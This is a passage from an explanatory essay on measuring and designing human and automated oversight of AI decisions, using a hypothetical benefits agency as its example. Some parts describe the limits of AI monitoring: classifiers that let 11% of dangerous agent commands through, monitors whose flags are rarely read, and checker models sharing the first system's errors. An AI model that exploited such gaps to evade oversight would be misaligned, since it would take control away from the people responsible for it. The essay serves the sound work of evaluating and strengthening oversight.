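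People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may work for code, which a programmer can watch and revert, but a caseworker has to step in before a payment is stopped.

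People at AI companies read very little of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calculates from Anthropic's reports that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them. That is roughly one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much review would be enough to reach a given level of reliability. The researchers had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about medical records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The systems were right 66–76% of the time on their own. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a clinician took over the answers in which each system had least confidence. To reach 76% reliability with statistical confidence, 14 of the systems would have to send between 21% and 68% of cases to a clinician. One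 of the other two could meet the target only by sending every case, and the other missed it.

Accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much review a system would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed review in 39% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 30%. The difference arose because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

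For a target of 85%, every system would need review in more than 90% of cases. This result follows largely from the method. The researchers assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time and added a safety margin of five points to each target, so an 85% target required 90%, the best result that human review could deliver. No clinician reviewed any of the answers. One system would have missed even the 76% target if clinicians had been right less than 89% of the time.

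### Rules, second systems and reversal

An automatic rule is the cheapest alternative to a human check, and sometimes a better one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate with three stages, in which some rules block dangerous actions, others allow harmless ones, and a person decides the rest. The benefits agency could block any proposal to stop a payment if the identity numbers don't match. That rule would catch this mix-up every time, while a tired reviewer could miss it.

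It would also make human review less valuable. If the rule removed four-fifths of the mistakes, only about 1% of the remaining proposals would be wrong. With the other figures unchanged, reviewing each one would then lose about 7 per claim. The agency could instead have caseworkers review only the claims that a rule can't settle, such as those that depend on whether someone had a good reason for missing an appointment. But a rule covers only the mistakes that the people who wrote it thought of. If nobody had told the programmers about the exception for new jobs, automatic checks against their specification wouldn't reveal it.

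A second AI system can cover more kinds of mistake. In Anthropic's study, an automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of dangerous commands would still get through. Adding a person would hardly have helped, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, which makes sense if they review a few important actions carefully instead of dozens of routine ones.

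A second system may make the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem measures this by dividing how often the checker misses the first system's errors by how often it misses errors from elsewhere. Suppose a second model misses 10% of the errors that the agency plants in test files. If it were equally good at finding the benefits system's mistakes, 0.5% of all proposals would be wrong and get through. But if both models treat a matching name as proof of identity, the second might miss 60% of those mistakes, and 3% of all proposals would be wrong and get through. The ratio would then be 6, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean that the two systems fail independently. Buying the second model from a different company doesn't guarantee a low ratio, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

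The last alternative is to let the action happen and reverse it if it was wrong. This lowers L, the loss from a wrong decision. If half of the wrongly stopped claimants appeal, and a successful appeal recovers 80% of their loss, L falls from 2,000 to 1,200 and the value of the check falls from 41.2 to 17.2. Reversal therefore makes the check less valuable but doesn't replace it. It also depends on claimants noticing the mistake and knowing how to appeal, and back payments won't undo an eviction.

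Restoring an earlier state doesn't always fix the cause, either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. If the agency restored the payment and reran the same system, it would get the same proposal.

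Reversal works better when the agency chooses a milder first action. Instead of stopping the payment, the system could automatically send the claimant a letter with the payroll record and a request to confirm whether it is theirs. The payment would continue in the meantime, and a caseworker would review the claim after the claimant replied or the deadline passed. A letter sent in error would only cost the agency postage and cause the claimant some worry.

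## Measuring whether reviewers catch wrong decisions

An agency has to find out whether the check it chooses stops wrong decisions. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), defines effective oversight by its tangible effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

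*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to assess human oversight: using a checklist and testing whether reviewers detect errors. Its example checklist items, based on Article 14 of the AI Act, include whether the reviewer knows that people tend to over-trust AI and whether there is a stop button. An agency could satisfy every item while its reviewers still approve every wrong proposal. Testing whether reviewers detect errors takes far more work, and the results may not carry over to another setting.

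### Approval, satisfaction and confidence

Suppose that 50 of the benefits system's 1,000 proposals are wrong, and caseworkers approve 950 proposals and reject 50. They may have rejected exactly the 50 wrong ones, or they may have rejected 50 at random and probably stopped only two or three mistakes. The approval rate is 95% in both cases, so it cannot show that a check works, although a very high rate can show that it is failing.

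Reviewers' satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether they catch wrong decisions. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who saw explanations of the system's verdict gave higher ratings for usefulness than people who saw none, but over-reliance did not differ significantly between the groups.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with confidence. They asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles in three stages.

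| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more confident only when they saw the explanation, but it didn't make them more accurate. In a later experiment with logic questions, however, the explanations that people rated clearest also led to the most correct answers. An agency can't tell whether ratings match accuracy without measuring both.

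### Four outcomes to count

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) lists four review outcomes that an evaluation should keep separate. The numbers here are invented.

| Outcome | In the benefits case | Out of 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Error caught | The caseworker rejects a proposal based on the wrong person's record | 30 |
| Error passed | The caseworker approves it | 20 |
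| Right decision changed | The caseworker rejects a sound proposal | 38 |
| Case escalated | The caseworker is unsure and sends the claim to a senior colleague | 0 |

The other 912 are correct proposals that the caseworkers approved. Lonkar's list leaves these out, but the agency needs them to work out the false-alarm rate. The catch rate is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 38 ÷ 950, or 4%.

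The catch rate depends on how the agency counts escalations. Suppose the caseworkers catch 25 of the 50 errors, pass 15 and escalate 10. The rate is 50% if escalations count as misses and 70% if they count as catches. The agency should report escalations separately and record what the senior colleague decides, because otherwise a team could look good by escalating every doubtful claim.

### Accuracy and the sensitivity index

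A reviewer who approves everything is 95% accurate when 5% of proposals are wrong. The caseworkers in the table are right about 30 + 912 = 942 proposals, or 94.2%. An agency that compared them by accuracy would prefer the reviewer who approves everything, even though that reviewer catches no wrong decisions.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory instead. This is a method from psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. The first of these is the sensitivity index, d′. With catch rate h and false-alarm rate f,

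d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the caseworkers above, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.04) is about −1.75, so d′ is about 2.0. We can picture every proposal as causing some doubt, with wrong proposals causing 2.0 standard deviations more on average. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong proposals equally often has a d′ of 0.

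The second quantity is the criterion, which is how much doubt a reviewer needs before rejecting a proposal:

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

Here c is about 0.75, which means that the caseworkers need quite a lot. If they became more suspicious without getting any better at telling right from wrong, they might catch 84% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 16%. Their d′ would still be 2.0. They would catch 12 more errors per 1,000 proposals and wrongly reject 114 more right ones. (Like the balanced verifiability score, d′ doesn't rise just because reviewers agree more.)

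The agency should publish h and f alongside d′, because d′ can't be calculated when either rate is 0% or 100%. Analysts usually fix this by adding half a case to each count. With 50 wrong proposals and 950 right ones, this gives the reviewer who approves everything a d′ of about 0.9, even though that reviewer caught none of the wrong ones.

Explanations can shift the criterion without improving d′. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between people with and without AI help. But people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was there, and the estimated shift was largest for those who also saw an explanation. People who knew more about the task were better at recognising themes, but this knowledge had no effect on their criterion.

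A language model used as the reviewer may reject more correct decisions when it sees a more detailed trace. In *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They caught at least 99% of the planted errors however detailed the trace was, partly because the evidence was always on display. But as the trace became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the worst-affected model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The two Claude models barely changed. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described reduced the problem.

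### A test with planted errors

To calculate a catch rate, the agency has to know which proposals are wrong. It seldom knows this for live claims, but it can plant errors in test claims:

1. **Plant the errors in the data.** The testers could add a second person with the claimant's name to a copy of the payroll file, then let the system write its own proposal and explanation. If they edited a finished proposal instead, it might contradict its explanation and give the error away.
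2. **Use several kinds of error.** These could include a name mix-up, an outdated limit, a missed exception and a single high month that the system treats as typical. A test with only name mix-ups would favour whichever explanation exposes them.
3. **Assign caseworkers at random** to a decision trace, a justification, a strategic explanation or no explanation. Each claim should appear with every type, so that one type doesn't get the easier claims.
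4. **Mix in right proposals**, and record the outcome and the time for each claim.
5. **Have another group decide the same claims without seeing any proposal.**

The last group shows how many errors caseworkers catch without the system. If they catch 80% and caseworkers with the system catch 60%, the proposals are making people miss errors they would otherwise have found. Ghanem recommends measuring this unaided rate periodically anyway, to check that reviewers can still do the job.

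The system is easier to score without a reviewer, because all of its errors go through. But its accuracy in the test is not very informative, because the testers decide how many errors to plant. To compare the system with and without review, the agency should calculate both accuracies using the share of live proposals that are wrong.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether reviewers notice planted errors. Twelve people with teaching experience scored videos, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with them. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points out of five. Given one changed score and one unchanged score, the experts' ratings would pick out the changed one 77% of the time, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.0 under the usual assumptions. The experts therefore did better than chance but were far from reliable. The researchers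 also discarded 8 of their 34 planted errors as invalid, so an agency should check its planted errors before the test.

Cohen and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of help. The AI they used was wrong on four questions in ten. On visual puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanation rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one only 16% of the time. This was the lowest rate of any group, though the differences were not quite statistically significant. On logic questions, people who saw such explanations had the highest rate, 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answer. The paper reports the same test statistic for this result and for accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error. Different models wrote the two sets of explanations, which may explain some of the difference between the tasks. Either way, an agency can't assume that an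 explanation that worked elsewhere will work on its own claims.

### How many errors to plant

The approximate 95% confidence interval for a catch rate h from n planted errors is

h ± 1.96 √(h(1 − h)/n)

If caseworkers catch 18 of 30 errors, their measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 42% to 78%. If they catch 120 of 200, the measured rate is the same, but the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. Even a team that catches all 30 errors could have a true catch rate of about 90%.

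Comparing types of explanation takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 70% in the share of planted errors caught, the agency would need about 350 judgements of planted errors for each type. This figure assumes that the judgements are independent. If 20 caseworkers each judge the same 10 errors, the agency has 200 judgements, but they cover only 10 errors.

### What planted errors miss

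Like automatic rules, planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of. Testers also need cases with a definite answer, so they will tend to leave out disputes over whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. Some decisions may also be unfair in ways that are visible only across many claims.

Reviewers may also behave differently in a test. Someone who finds an error in one of every three claims is likely to stay more alert than someone who finds one in every twenty. The agency can reduce this effect by mixing a few test claims into ordinary work, as long as none of them can reach the payment system.

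Reviewers may also find the system's own errors harder to catch than planted ones. Ghanem's ratio for a second AI system can also measure this in people. If caseworkers miss 40% of planted errors and 70% of the system's own, the ratio is 70/40, or 1.75. Ghanem expects a higher ratio when people see the system's verdict before forming their own view, but this is still a hypothesis.

To measure the second figure, someone who hasn't seen the proposals has to decide a random sample of real claims from scratch. This takes a lot of work because few approved proposals are wrong. In the example above, caseworkers approved 932 proposals and 20 of them were wrong, so a sample of 200 approved claims would contain only about four errors. But the only other way to find kinds of error that nobody has thought of is to wait for claimants to appeal.

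### How much an explanation could help

A planted-error test might show that an explanation made no difference without showing why. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, approach this by calculating the most that any explanation could achieve. They imagine a perfect user, who knows exactly how the information in a case relates to the right answer and always makes the best decision. They then compare three quantities:

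- **Theoretic value:** how much better the perfect user does with the information in each case than without it.
- **Human-complementary value:** how much of that improvement people's own decisions don't already capture.
- **Behavioural value:** how much better real people do with the explanation than without it.

Suppose the benefits agency gives one point for each right decision. With no information about individual claims, the best policy is to approve everything, which scores 95%. If a perfect reader of the files would score 99%, the theoretic value is 4 percentage points. Caseworkers score 94.2% without an explanation and, say, 96% with one. The explanation's behavioural value is 1.8 percentage points, which leaves the caseworkers 3 percentage points short of the perfect reader.

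The perfect user gains nothing from the explanation, because the system computes it from the case and its own prediction, and the perfect user already has all the information in both. Explanations help real people notice things they would otherwise overlook.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to two earlier studies: an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on book and beer reviews, and a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews.

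| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlights on influential words | +10 points |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar examples | +8 points |
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlights on random words | +7 points |
| Book reviews | Four types | 0 to +1 point |
| Beer reviews | Four types | −2 to 0 points |

When people tried to spot fake reviews unaided, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible improvement, so explanations had plenty of room to help. On the book and beer reviews, the explanations added almost nothing that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues point out that this analysis would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the experiment.

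The random highlights contained no useful information, yet they helped almost as much as the real ones. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from closer reading, or from people agreeing with the system more.

Designers need to know what limits reviewers' ability to catch errors. If even a perfect reader couldn't find the errors, perhaps because the payroll file has no identity numbers, the agency needs better data rather than a better explanation. If the information is there and caseworkers already use it, an explanation will add little. If they miss it, a different explanation, more training or more time could help. Guo and colleagues suggest piloting the task without explanations first, then choosing the explanation that covers what people miss.

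They also disagree with Fok and Weld that an explanation has to let people verify the answer. A caseworker can't verify a particular claim from a note that a third of the system's name-only matches are wrong, but the note is a good reason to open the record. This seems right, though it only helps if there is a record to open.

### What experiments on people and AI have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together. It combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for 420 newer papers on generative AI. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g.

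| People with AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 review, the loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a caseworker does. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One experiment in the review shows both patterns. The AI was 73% accurate both at identifying fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People were 55% accurate on the hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI.

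These averages combine very different experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss in the 2024 review disappears when only the studies from 2022–23 are included. In a newer experiment, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone.

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review. In the update, studies with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. The explanations could simply have led people to agree more with an AI that was better than they were. AI agents also carried out most of the update, with only small human checks.

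Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the 2024 review and found that participants were told afterwards whether answers were right in only 10 of the 74 papers. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When they had both, the combination tended to do better (+0.30), though the interval for that figure includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so other differences between them could explain the contrast.

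Most of these experiments measured overall performance, but an agency wants a check to catch wrong decisions. Caseworkers who are 94.2% accurate when using a 95% accurate system would count as a loss in these reviews, even though they prevent 30 claimants from losing their payments by mistake.

### What to do when the catch rate is low

The agency's first option is to change the explanation, using the results for each kind of error to decide where to start. If caseworkers catch outdated limits but miss name mix-ups, the screen probably lacks the evidence needed to spot a mix-up, and the agency should add the two identity numbers. If they miss every kind of error, rewording the explanation is unlikely to help.

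The second option is to change the reviewer's task. With planted errors, the agency can tell caseworkers the same day which ones they missed. It could also divide the work between software and caseworkers. In the 2026 update, results were better when the work was divided, though this too is only a correlation. If caseworkers do better alone than with the system, the agency could ask for their judgement separately and combine it with the system's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this approach with giving people the AI's advice, where success depends on how well they can tell good advice from bad. The drawback of asking for separate judgements is that caseworkers have to decide each claim without help.

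The agency should repeat the test after any such change, and measure both accuracy and the share of the system's errors that reviewers correct. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened on the visual puzzles if the AI's answer had been accepted whenever its probabilities clearly favoured one option, and people had decided the rest. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of the AI's errors that people corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%.

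The third option is to stop relying on the review. With the costs in the previous section, a check breaks even at a catch rate of 18.8%. A team that caught 6 of 30 planted errors (20%) would be just above that, but the interval runs from about 6% to 34%, so the agency should plant more errors before deciding. If the rate is well below the break-even point, the caseworkers' time is better spent elsewhere. The system would still make wrong proposals, so the agency would need a rule or a letter to the claimant to catch them. If it has neither, it shouldn't let the system stop payments.
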